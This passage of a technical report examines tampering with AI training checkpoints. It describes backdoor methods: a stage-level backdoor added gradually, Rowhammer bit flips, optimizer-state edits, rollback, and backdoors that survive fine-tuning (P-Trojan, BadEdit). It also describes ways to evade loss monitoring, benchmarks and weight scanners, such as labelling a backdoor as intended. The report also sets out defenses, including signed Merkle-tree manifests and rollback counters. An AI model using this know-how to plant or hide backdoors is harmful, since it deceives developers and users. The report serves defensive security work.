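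The effect of an edit also depends on which copy of a weight the attacker changes. If a checkpoint contains both the 16-bit weights and the master copy, an edit to only the 16-bit weights would probably disappear from the training run at once, because the optimizer recalculates them from the master copy at every step. But the edit would still reach anyone who evaluates or fine-tunes the model from the 16-bit files.

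Replacing the whole model gives the attacker the most freedom. The substitute needs weight arrays of the same shapes and a loss close to the original's, or the loss curve will jump when training restarts. The obvious way to meet both requirements is to steal the checkpoint and fine-tune it. The attacker would then have to upload terabytes of data to the developer's systems, unless they could do the fine-tuning on the developer's own cluster. No public report describes anyone doing this to a frontier training run.

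### Is one shard enough?

An experiment on decentralized training, in which machines with different owners train one model together, suggests that an attacker may not need to change the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, a common way to split a model across machines, each machine holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next stage.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, gave an attacker control of one such stage. Ersoy and Blagoev work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralized training. The team divided Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a model with about one billion weights, into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled only the second stage and did not see the model's input or output text.

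The attacker prepared the backdoor in advance by training only the second stage of a separate copy of the public model. The training examples paired dangerous requests with harmful answers if a trigger word was present and with safe answers if it was not. The attacker then subtracted the original weights from the trained weights to get the change that produces the backdoor. While the real model was training on conversations about finance, the attacker added this change to its second stage a little at a time.

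| Test with dangerous requests | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without an attack | 20% |
| After the attack, with the trigger word | 94% |
| After the attack and a further round of safety training, with the trigger word | Just over 60% |

A second model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Without the trigger word, the attacked model behaved much like a normally fine-tuned model, with almost the same loss on the finance data. The gradual approach was important because, as Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* explains, adding the entire change at once caused a large spike in the loss, and safety training then erased the backdoor.

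Each stage's weights end up in particular shards of the checkpoint. Someone who can write to those shards could make the same change to the stored files, so write access to part of a checkpoint might be enough to backdoor the whole model. This is an inference, because the experiment changed a stage during training, not a stored file. Several things would make the attack on files harder in practice.

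To prepare the change, the attacker needs the current weights. Llama's weights can be downloaded, but an attacker targeting an unreleased model would have to steal them or at least have read access to them. The attacker in the experiment also controlled a quarter of the layers. In the Solar Open run, most machines wrote shards that each made up only about 2% of the checkpoint, and nobody knows whether controlling so small a part would be enough. Shards can also cut across layers instead of following the boundaries between stages.

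Timing is another obstacle. A change to a stored file has an effect only if the job loads that file, so a single edit resembles the all-at-once version that was easy to spot. To spread the change over several restarts, the attacker would need the job to read from the altered storage each time. A cluster that recovers from copies in memory, as Meta's does, may seldom do so. But an attacker who edits the final checkpoint after safety training doesn't need the backdoor to survive further safety training.

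An attacker who controls a live stage can also disrupt training in ways that write access to a file doesn't allow. *SENTINEL (2026)*, a paper on checking this kind of training, points out that machines in current decentralized systems exchange signals between stages without verifying them. A malicious machine can disrupt the run by sending false signals, even if it never alters its own weights.

### Optimizer state and data position

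An attacker could leave the weights alone and change the saved optimizer values used to compute their next updates. If Adam's average squared gradient, v, is far too small, the next updates are too large and can wreck the model. If v is far too large, the affected weights barely change. A false value of the average gradient, m, pushes a weight in a direction the attacker chooses.

These false values do not last. At each step Adam multiplies the old m by β₁, which is usually 0.9, so an error in m halves in about seven steps. After 100 steps, 0.003% of it is left. An error in v takes about 14 steps to halve if β₂ is 0.95, and about 690 if it is 0.999. But the weights have moved in the meantime. If someone adds an amount Δ to m, and v stays roughly constant, the size of the extra movement is

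η · Δ/√v · (β₁ + β₁² + β₁³ + …)

The sum in brackets comes to 9 when β₁ is 0.9. The lasting change to the weight is therefore about nine times as large as Δ would cause in a single update at full strength, while the evidence in the optimizer state fades. Later gradients may reverse this change if it raises the loss. All of this follows from Adam's formula, but whether anyone could plant a working backdoor this way is an open question.

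An attacker who changed the saved position in the training data could make the run repeat or skip some text. They could not add new text without also having access to the data, and skipping a few batches out of a million would make little difference. A larger jump might leave out a whole topic or a set of examples the developer added for safety. An attacker who had already planted text in the data might also try to make the run train on it again. Changing the random-number state would do less harm, but it would stop engineers from repeating the run exactly.

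### Old and missing checkpoints

In a rollback, the attacker replaces the current checkpoint with an earlier one, which requires no knowledge of how the model works. A signature check does not reveal the swap because the older file is genuine and its signature is still valid. Rolling back a run on 16,384 GPUs by one day would mean repeating about 393,000 GPU-hours of work, which would cost nearly $800,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

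If an attacker replaced a checkpoint with an older one during pre-training, engineers would probably notice that the step count had gone backwards. The swap could be less obvious to a team fine-tuning a finished checkpoint from storage. That team would then build on a model without any repairs or safety training added since the older version. An attacker could also restore only some of the old shards, leaving a model with parts from different steps. Late in training, when the weights change slowly, these parts might fit together well enough for the job to continue.

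Deletion is the simplest attack, but it may have no immediate effect. The training job keeps its state in memory and continues until a failure forces it to load a checkpoint. Copies in other machines' memory can cover the loss of one machine, so the missing files might matter only when the whole cluster has to restart. An attacker who can also stop the job can make sure that its progress is lost. If no other copy exists at the end of training, the developer loses the entire model. Deleting older checkpoints does less damage to the run, but it removes versions that investigators would want to compare with the current one.

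### Changes in memory before a save

A checkpoint can also be wrong from the moment the job writes it. Rowhammer is an attack on memory chips in which a program accesses one row of memory so often that electric charge leaks from the neighboring rows and some of their bits flip. A program without special permissions can use this to change another program's data on the same machine.

A single bit can matter a great deal, because computers store a weight in a form of scientific notation. Flipping a bit in the exponent can multiply the weight by 2, by 16 or by 65,536, depending on the bit. When a model is only answering users, the change disappears once the server reloads the weights from storage. During training, the optimizer builds on it. If a fault adds δ to a weight w, the next update produces

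w + δ − η · m / (√v + ε)

An error in the copy of a weight that the optimizer updates persists unless later gradients happen to counteract it. At the next save, the job writes the altered value into the checkpoint. A hash that the job calculates at that point will match the file, because the value was already wrong when the job saved it. A fault in the 16-bit working copy lasts only one step, although it can affect that step's gradient.

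Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, in *DeepVenom*, used Rowhammer to plant backdoors in image models while a victim was fine-tuning them. The victim was using a public model, so the attackers could search their own copy for bits that would create the backdoor if flipped. They then flipped those bits in the victim's memory over several rounds so that further training would not erase the backdoor. Across four types of model and five image datasets, between 11 and 49 flips were enough. The backdoored models gave images with the trigger pattern the attacker's chosen label 97.8% of the time on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by 0.1%.

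That attack requires the attacker to know the victim's task and have a small part of its data. *WBP*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues, removes this requirement. Its backdoor makes the model give a wrong label, but the attacker can't choose which one. It worked 99.3% of the time on average, with as few as 11 bit flips. When they adapted an older backdoor method to bit flips, it succeeded only 1.8% of the time with 500 flips, so choosing the right bits matters much more than flipping many.

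Both attacks were demonstrated under conditions very different from those of a frontier training run. The targets were image classifiers built on public models, and the attacker was running a program on the same physical machine. The DeepVenom experiments mainly targeted training on CPUs, with the weights in the machine's main memory, whereas frontier laboratories train on GPUs and seldom share those machines with outsiders. However, large runs also copy weights from memory into checkpoints. The 32 damaged weights that Salpekar and colleagues found at Meta show that hardware can alter a model of that size without any attacker.

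### The ByteDance case

Altered training code, like a memory fault, can cause a job to train a faulty model and then save it correctly. The best-known case of sabotage in AI training, at ByteDance in 2024, involved code. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously" interfering with model training in its commercial technology team. South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* describes an internal notice that accused the intern of tampering with code to disrupt a research project because of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. The notice also cited a significant waste of resources.

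Rumors on Chinese social media put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called both figures "seriously exaggerated". The company also denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models. It later sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), which suggests how large a loss it thought it could argue for in court.

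In 2024, anonymous writers who said they were former colleagues of a ByteDance intern accused him of changing other people's model weights and using a checkpoint to open a backdoor into the system. ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs* contains a translation. Wu, writing for TechNode, cites a Chinese media report that the intern had exploited a flaw in Hugging Face to put destructive code into shared models. Unsafe loading of pickle files could explain both claims, but neither account describes the method in enough detail to confirm this.

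Former colleagues published a longer account in October 2026, some of them under their own names. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarizes it and warns that it gives only one side. The former colleagues allege interference with the data order, the optimizer and weight loading, and say the team repeatedly had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. They also say that training in an earlier project recovered after a researcher stopped using the shared storage and downloaded a public model's weights again.

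In a podcast that month, the former intern admitted using a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but denied a longer campaign. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026) presents both accounts. The outlet found that two of the three named witnesses it checked were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. This makes it more likely that the document came from the team, but does not prove the technical claims.

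According to the same report, the trial court ordered the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million yuan in damages and a public apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026.

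## Would anyone notice a tampered checkpoint?

Developers would probably notice crude tampering. They record the loss throughout training, so a badly damaged checkpoint would give a higher loss than they expect from the log. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, therefore rank direct changes to weights below poisoned training data as a threat. They write that random noise makes the loss jump, and that setting weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern of zeros. They worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying where each one came from.

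Banerjee and Aarne argue this from general principles and do not test it. Noise and zeroed weights are also much blunter than the targeted changes in the ROME and Gensyn experiments.

### Why the loss can stay the same

Suppose an attacker adds a small change δ to the weights. The loss then changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient and H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Random noise has a component in every direction, including the steep ones. If the noise has variance σ² in every weight, the g term averages to zero and the loss rises by about ½σ² times the total curvature. An attacker who chooses δ can avoid the steep directions, and has many choices because the loss in a large network is nearly flat in most directions.

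The change still has to alter the model's behavior when the trigger appears, and the loss on that text may rise a lot. But the developer sees an average loss, which rises by only p × D if a share p of the text contains the trigger and the loss on that text rises by D. If the trigger affects one token in ten million and the loss on those tokens rises by 10, the average rises by 0.000001.

Ordinary variation between batches is far larger. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, the average over a batch of 16 million tokens varies by about 3/√16,000,000 = 0.00075, or 750 times as much. Real batches vary more because neighboring tokens are related. If the trigger is a random string that never occurs in the training text, p is zero and the loss curve shows no sign of the backdoor, apart from any side effects on other text.

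### Benchmarks miss it too

A benchmark score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on checking outsourced training by repeating parts of it, compared normal and attacked training runs of 10,000 steps for ResNet-152, an image classifier, and Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The attacker picked ten inputs and a wrong answer for each. For each input, the attacker altered 100 of the training steps by adding a gradient that pushed the model toward the wrong answer. All ten manipulations succeeded on both models.

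| Model | Measure | Attacked run | Change from normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Top-1 accuracy | 93.060% | −0.080 points |
| ResNet-152 | Top-5 accuracy | 99.790% | None |
| Qwen3-4B | Top-1 accuracy | 91.358% | +0.024 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Top-5 accuracy | 96.956% | −0.004 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Whole sequence correct | 4.0% | −0.5 points |

Qwen3-4B's top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice, was slightly higher after the attack. The share of sequences it got entirely right fell from 4.5% to 4.0%, but a developer would need to compare that with a normal run to notice anything odd, and developers usually train a large model only once.

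Su and colleagues manipulated training steps rather than stored files. Their result about benchmarks also applies to edited checkpoints, because benchmarks test only the final weights, and writing the same weights directly into a checkpoint would give identical scores. The method of attack is different, though. Their attacker spread each change over 100 steps, while a file edit happens all at once and is more likely to cause a spike in the loss.

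The manipulations were also small, each changing a single answer. In a related test with 100 targets, Su and colleagues chose inputs for which the model gave two answers almost equal scores. A backdoor that makes a model comply with every dangerous request is a much larger change and could leave more of a trace.

### Backdoors that no test can find

For some kinds of model, a backdoor can be provably impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key, which lets the trainer flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether an honest or a dishonest trainer produced the model. "Efficient" means that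 the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

What Goldwasser and colleagues could prove depends on what the customer can examine:

| The customer can | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Only send inputs and see answers | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Read all the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer, built on random features | Certain lattice problems are hard even for the best algorithms |

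In the version for customers who can only send inputs, the trainer builds a signature checker into the network. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as the message's digital signature, and it changes the answer only if the signature is valid. Nobody without the secret key can find an input on which the original and altered models give different answers. However, someone who reads the weights might recognize the checker.

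The version that stays hidden even from a customer with the weights uses a random-feature network, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, then runs the rest of training exactly as agreed. An efficient test that could tell them from truly random numbers would also solve lattice problems on which much modern cryptography relies. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with another type of neuron, ReLU, based on a different hardness assumption.

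Training changes every layer of a language model, so it is not a random-feature network. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of hidden backdoor can survive gradient descent, but they prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent never alters it. This would protect a signature checker from fine-tuning. But it would be a poor way to tamper with a training run, because a run resumed from such a checkpoint would stop learning, and the extra layer would appear in the file's list of tables.

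A developer who has a trusted copy of the original checkpoint, or just its hash, can detect tampering despite the theorem. The customer in the theorem has to judge whether a model looks honest with nothing to compare it to, but the developer can check whether the file matches the original. A backdoored file must differ from the original in at least one bit, so this check exposes the change however well the attacker has disguised its purpose. The developer can reject the file without understanding the change.

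This works only if the original was clean. In Goldwasser and colleagues' setting, the trainer is dishonest from the start, so no clean original exists. There is also no clean original if a fault or an attack alters the model in memory before the job saves it.

A more recent theorem favors the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such training teaches the model the rule that recognizes triggers, so a defender who has the weights and as many labeled examples of triggers as the attacker used can learn the same rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

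Kaneko's result would cover a substitute model that an attacker made by ordinary fine-tuning on mislabeled examples, but not hand-edited weights, which can contain a hidden key. Also, a defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has no labeled triggers to learn from.

### Does more training remove the backdoor?

If nobody notices a backdoor, later training might still erase it. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested this on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They planted a backdoor that made the model refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in a film-review sentiment task. Then they fine-tuned the model twice, once on clean examples of that task and once on coding and mathematics with some of the clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

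| Method | At the start | After the clean reviews | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (a fixed trigger of rare tokens) | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNet-CE (a trigger optimized to work well at the start) | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit (weights edited directly) | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan (Cui and colleagues' method) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan uses a trigger chosen so that the gradient for learning the backdoor points in much the same direction as the gradient for the normal task. Clean training on that task then also strengthens the backdoor. The backdoor still worked on 99% to 100% of triggered inputs in all three models after both rounds. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round, the success rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B dropped to 67%, so the near-perfect persistence depends on the developer continuing to train on the task the attacker chose.

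BadEdit matters more for checkpoint tampering, because it needs no poisoned training data and changes the weights directly. Cui and colleagues count its low success rate against it, but that rate fell substantially only on the smallest model, from 69% at the start to 51% at the end. On LLaMA3.2-1B, it rose from 49% to 55%. Someone who can write to a checkpoint once might well accept a backdoor that works half the time.

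P-Trojan was sometimes more noticeable than Cui and colleagues suggest. After both rounds of fine-tuning, their backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, while a model without a backdoor solved 59%. A team that knew what score to expect would have investigated the drop. The other two models showed no such loss.

Results for image classifiers are similar. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) trained ResNet18, a small classifier, on ten types of image, split into five tasks of two types each, and planted the backdoor during the first task. They compared two new attacks with three older ones, using a training method called Learning without Forgetting. Averaged over the five tasks, the older attacks succeeded 73% to 75% of the time and faded as the model learned more. The new attack that altered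 the loss calculation in every task averaged 92%, and the one that interfered with only a single task averaged 90%.

The single-task attack puts the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for the task the model has just learned. Guo and colleagues found that these neurons change little as the model learns later tasks. In a run with another training method, their weights changed by 0.05 on average over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. The attack also worked on BERT, a small language model, with an average success rate of 93% as the model learned to sort newsgroup posts in ten successive tasks.

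None of these experiments comes close to continuing the pre-training of a frontier model on trillions of tokens, which changes the weights much more than a short round of fine-tuning. But safety training is also short, and Microsoft cites earlier work in which Anthropic found that a range of safety training methods failed to remove backdoors. A developer therefore cannot count on the last stages of training to remove a backdoor from a checkpoint.

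### Scanning the weights

Several research groups have built scanners that look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's is the best known, and Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) introduces it as a practical tool for finding sleeper agents, models that behave badly only when a trigger is present. Because models tend to memorize the training examples that created a backdoor, the scanner has the model generate text freely, collects recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers and internal attention suspiciously.

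According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

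The scanner has trouble when the trigger is a topic rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The experiment tested only this sampling step, and a longer search might have found more. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly could be even harder to detect, because the model would have had no poisoned examples to memorize.

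Other scanners examine the weights themselves. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) tests a detector on models with directly edited weights. The detector used two features of the weights and no clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models but also 10 of 31 clean ones.

Tampering is easier to detect with a copy of the model from before the change. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights. The backdoor made the fine-tuned model replace the host in a web address with a different one. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. But when its instructions described the redirect as intended, it flagged only 1 of the 47. An insider who writes the description of a change could therefore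 get a backdoor through by describing it as intended.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also starts from the change in weights during fine-tuning. Its original statistic wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at an unusually low learning rate. After a correction for the size of the weight change, the statistic flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that experiment.

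| Scanner | Needs the earlier weights? | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's search for memorized triggers | No | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Detector using two features of the weights | No | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
| Language model reading a summary of the change | Yes | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
| Corrected statistic on the weight change | Yes | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

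The rows are not directly comparable, because each scanner was tested on different backdoors in different models. Even a 2% false-alarm rate is a burden if tampering is rare. If an attacker had altered one of Lablup's 523 checkpoints, a scanner with the language-model reader's error rates would have an 85% chance of flagging it, but would also flag about 11 clean checkpoints. A scanner with the two-feature detector's false-alarm rate would flag about 168 clean ones. Engineers could avoid most of these false alarms by scanning only the few checkpoints that go on to another stage of training.

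Attackers can also try to hide a backdoor from a scanner. The corrected statistic gave the same scores when the attacker camouflaged the backdoor, but the camouflage didn't touch layers 6 to 8, where the scanner's signal was strongest. An attacker who knew this would presumably camouflage those layers first. The margin also shrank on other models. On SmolLM2, the small model used to develop the method, backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold. On a Qwen model, some scored only 1.34 times the threshold, and that threshold was based on a single clean model.

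Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test on their image classifiers, adapting their attack to two defenses. SentiNet looks for a part of the image that dominates the model's decision, and I-BAU searches for possible triggers and retrains the model to ignore them. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defense, 89.5% against SentiNet and 88% against I-BAU.

Detectors that monitor a running model are good at catching triggered inputs. BadActs caught 99% of the triggered inputs to a Qwen2.5-1.5B model backdoored with P-Trojan, though it also flagged 10% of normal inputs. Such a detector can help once the model is in use, but it can't show that a stored checkpoint is clean, because nobody has yet supplied the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored language models for testing scanners under these harder conditions, with no trusted reference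 model and no certainty that a backdoor exists.

### When the hardware gets the blame

Even a visible anomaly may not lead anyone to suspect tampering, because large training runs produce many anomalies on their own. One source is silent data corruption, in which a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that they miss faults in unprotected parts of the chip's logic. Many of these faults come from slight manufacturing defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of machines that had failed in real use, notes that such faults often appear only under certain conditions or after long stress. A faulty machine can therefore pass its next test.

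Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one every nine days. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) and *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) both use these figures, which come from the companies' earlier reports on those models. If Meta's rate grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have an event about every day and a half. The true rate must be higher, since Meta could count only the corruption it noticed.

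An engineer who sees the loss jump after a restart therefore has a likely innocent explanation. The usual response is to restore an earlier checkpoint and replace the suspect machine, which also removes the tampering if the earlier checkpoint is clean. But the attacker still has access and can try again, and nobody has a reason to preserve the altered file as evidence.

A hash can help distinguish a file that was already wrong when the job saved it from one that someone edited later, because only the edited file will fail to match its hash. But storage can also alter a file by accident. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that found 128 MB permanently corrupted out of about 97 petabytes written over six months. At that rate, a 14 TB checkpoint would contain about 18 kilobytes of errors on average, though newer storage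 may corrupt less data and errors tend to come in clumps.

A mismatch shows that a file has changed but not why. Comparing the file with an intact copy would usually reveal the cause. A failing disk tends to leave a continuous stretch of meaningless data, while an edit like ROME's shifts the values across a whole matrix by small, related amounts, which no known hardware fault would do.

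## How can a saved checkpoint be shown to be unchanged?

A developer can record a checkpoint's hash when the training job saves it, then hash the file again and compare the two before anything loads it. A saved file should never change, so any difference is a reason not to load it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the live model, by contrast, has no stable hash to check against because its weights change too often during training.

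The full procedure has five steps:

1. The training job hashes each shard as it writes it.
2. The job combines the shard hashes into a single hash, using a Merkle tree.
3. The job puts that hash into a manifest, a short description of the checkpoint, and signs the manifest.
4. A separate system stores the signed manifest, out of reach of anyone who can change the checkpoint.
5. Before another job loads the checkpoint, a checking program hashes the shards again and compares the results with the manifest.

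### Hashing the shards

The training job should hash the checkpoint's bytes in its own memory as it writes them to storage. If it saves the file and then reads it back to hash it, someone could alter the file in between, and the signature would cover the altered version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) proposes a way to check models on GPUs, but its sample code for saving a checkpoint writes the file and then reopens it to hash it.

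A Merkle tree hashes the shard hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. Suppose a checkpoint has eight shards. H1 is the hash of shard 1, H12 is the hash of H1 followed by H2, and so on. The stars mark the hashes that change if someone alters a single bit of shard 6:

```
                        root*
                 /                \
           H1234                    H5678*
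          /     \                  /      \
       H12       H34           H56*        H78
      /   \     /   \         /   \       /   \
    H1    H2   H3    H4     H5    H6*   H7    H8
```

Altering one shard changes four of the 15 hashes, including the root, so comparing the roots is enough to detect the change. A developer who kept the whole tree can then find the altered shard by following the mismatches down from the root. A machine that loads only shard 6 can check it without reading the other seven. It hashes the shard, combines the result with H5, H78 and H1234 in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root.

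Checking one of n shards against the root of a hash tree takes log₂ n extra hashes, rounded up. For 1,000 shards, that is 10 hashes, or 320 bytes with the common hash function SHA-256. The saving is small, because a plain list of all 1,000 hashes takes only 32 KB. The tree becomes useful when the pieces are much smaller. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes models in blocks of 8,192 bytes so that thousands of GPU threads can work at once. A 14 TB checkpoint has 1.7 billion such blocks. A list of their hashes would fill 55 GB, but checking one block against the root takes only 31 hashes, or about 1 KB.

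### What goes into the manifest

The root hash identifies a set of files, but not the run or step they belong to. The manifest adds the run and step, and the signature covers all of it.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Run | Prevents the substitution of a genuine checkpoint from another run |
| Step | Lets the loading job compare the checkpoint with the training log |
| Save number | Increases by one with each manifest, as protection against rollback |
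| Shard list, with names, sizes, hashes and the tree's root | Reveals altered, missing, renamed and added files |
| Code version | Helps investigators find every checkpoint that a faulty version of the software wrote |
| Configuration, or its hash | Reveals a changed learning rate or other setting |
| Hash of the previous manifest | Links the saves in order, so that nobody can remove or insert one unnoticed |

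The checking program has to compare the whole list of files. *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, a change to Sigstore's open-source signing software, warns that a program that looks up files one at a time can miss a deleted file, a renamed file, or two files with swapped names. Many layers of a language model have the same shape, so a model with two swapped shards might load without an error.

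In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) list what Google records for each model, including a unique version number, date, format, location, size, owner and SHA-256 hash. They found it difficult to add such record-keeping to existing training workflows, which is a good reason to set it up before a long run starts. Banerjee and Aarne would also record the sources of the training data and the results of evaluations. They consider recording every training step, with gradients and data batches, but expect this to cause major storage bottlenecks. A manifest for each save is tiny by comparison. At 100 bytes per shard, a list of 1,000 shards takes up 100 KB.

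### Separate records and rollback

An attacker who can write to a checkpoint can also replace an unsigned hash stored next to it. A signature prevents this, but the attacker can still delete the manifest or restore an old one along with its files. The manifest should therefore go to a system where the training job can add entries but nobody can edit them. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, takes this approach. After each pass through the data, the scientist hashes the checkpoints from that pass into a Merkle tree and writes only the root to a separate ledger. The scientist can then delete most of the checkpoints, and a verifier can still check the remaining ones against the root.

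Separate storage does not by itself prevent a rollback attack, because the old signature is still valid. The chain of manifest hashes doesn't prevent one either, because a chain that ends at save 118 is as valid as one that ends at save 120. The checking program must get the number of the latest save from a source the attacker doesn't control.

A counter in a separate service stops an attacker from passing off an old, validly signed checkpoint as the latest one. Once all the shards of save 120 are in storage, the job raises the counter from 119 to 120, and the service never lets it go down. At a restart, the checking program rejects any manifest with a save number below the counter, so it rejects save 118 even though its signature is valid. If the attacker restores only some shards from save 118, their hashes won't match those in manifest 120.

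The step number could not replace the save number, because engineers sometimes return to an earlier step on purpose. For example, if the loss has been abnormal since step 50,000 and they want to restart from there, they sign a new manifest, number 121, that lists the shards from that step. The save number rises even though the step number falls, and the signature shows who approved the restart.

The job should raise the counter only after it has finished saving. If it raises the counter earlier and the cluster fails before the save is finished, the checking program will reject every complete checkpoint. An attacker could cause the same failure by raising the counter to a million, so the service should accept only the next number. It should also store the manifest's hash with that number, to reveal any second, different checkpoint labelled "save 120". A team that fine-tunes one particular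 finished model doesn't need a counter and can instead write the expected root hash into the job's settings.

Comparing hashes can also expose labeling mistakes. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, required every checkpoint from a run to have a different hash. Pythia-2.8B, an openly published model, failed this test because files in a widely copied version had different checkpoint labels but identical weights. Checking file sizes and confirming that the files loaded would not have revealed the error, nor would verifying a signature if the publisher had signed the files with the wrong labels.

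### Checking before loading

The check has to finish before any loading code opens the files, because a pickle file can run an attacker's commands as it loads. Gan and Ghodsi's software hashes the weights after they have reached GPU memory. This is fast and detects altered weights, but it is safe only with a format like safetensors, which does not run code stored in the file.

Files missing from the manifest are dangerous too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 of the signing software added an option to ignore them. This is convenient when logs are saved in the same folder, but an attacker could then add a pickle file that the checking program skips and the loading program opens. The release notes also describe a bug in version 1.0, the first stable version, that could make the command-line tool report a pass and return the success code when verification had failed. A training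 script that relied on that code would have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug, but developers should still test their own checks with a deliberately altered file.

If the checking program reads a shard from shared storage and the job later reads it again, an attacker can swap the file between the two reads, so even a correct check can miss the change. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara criticize existing tools for allowing it, but their own sample loader hashes a file and then has PyTorch open the same file again. Their full design would run the check and the model inside one hardware-protected environment, but this depends on an Intel technology they list as a future capability.

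A simpler remedy is to read each shard once into memory that only the job can write to, hash that copy, and load the weights from it. Large jobs often avoid having every machine read from storage. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which one replica of the model fetches the checkpoint from cloud storage after a restart and sends the weights to the others. Only that replica has to check the files, but the others then depend on it and on the network between them to deliver the correct weights.

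### How long hashing takes

A checkpoint of S bytes spread evenly over N machines takes S/(N × r) seconds to hash if each machine hashes r bytes per second. For a 14 TB checkpoint on 1,000 machines, each machine hashes 14 GB, which takes 7 seconds at 2 GB per second. If the spread is uneven, hashing finishes when the machine with the most data is done. In the Solar Open run, most machines wrote 26 GB each, which would take 13 seconds to hash at the same speed.

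The 2 GB per second is an assumption, and measured speeds differ widely. Gan and Ghodsi took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL on a CPU, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save it. The model has about 1.6 billion weights, or 6.4 GB at 32 bits each, so the slowest function processed about 0.25 GB per second. On a GPU, they hashed the same model up to 269 times as fast with SHA-3. If the 26 seconds also refer to SHA-3, the GPU reached about 66 GB per second. SHA-256 was only 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

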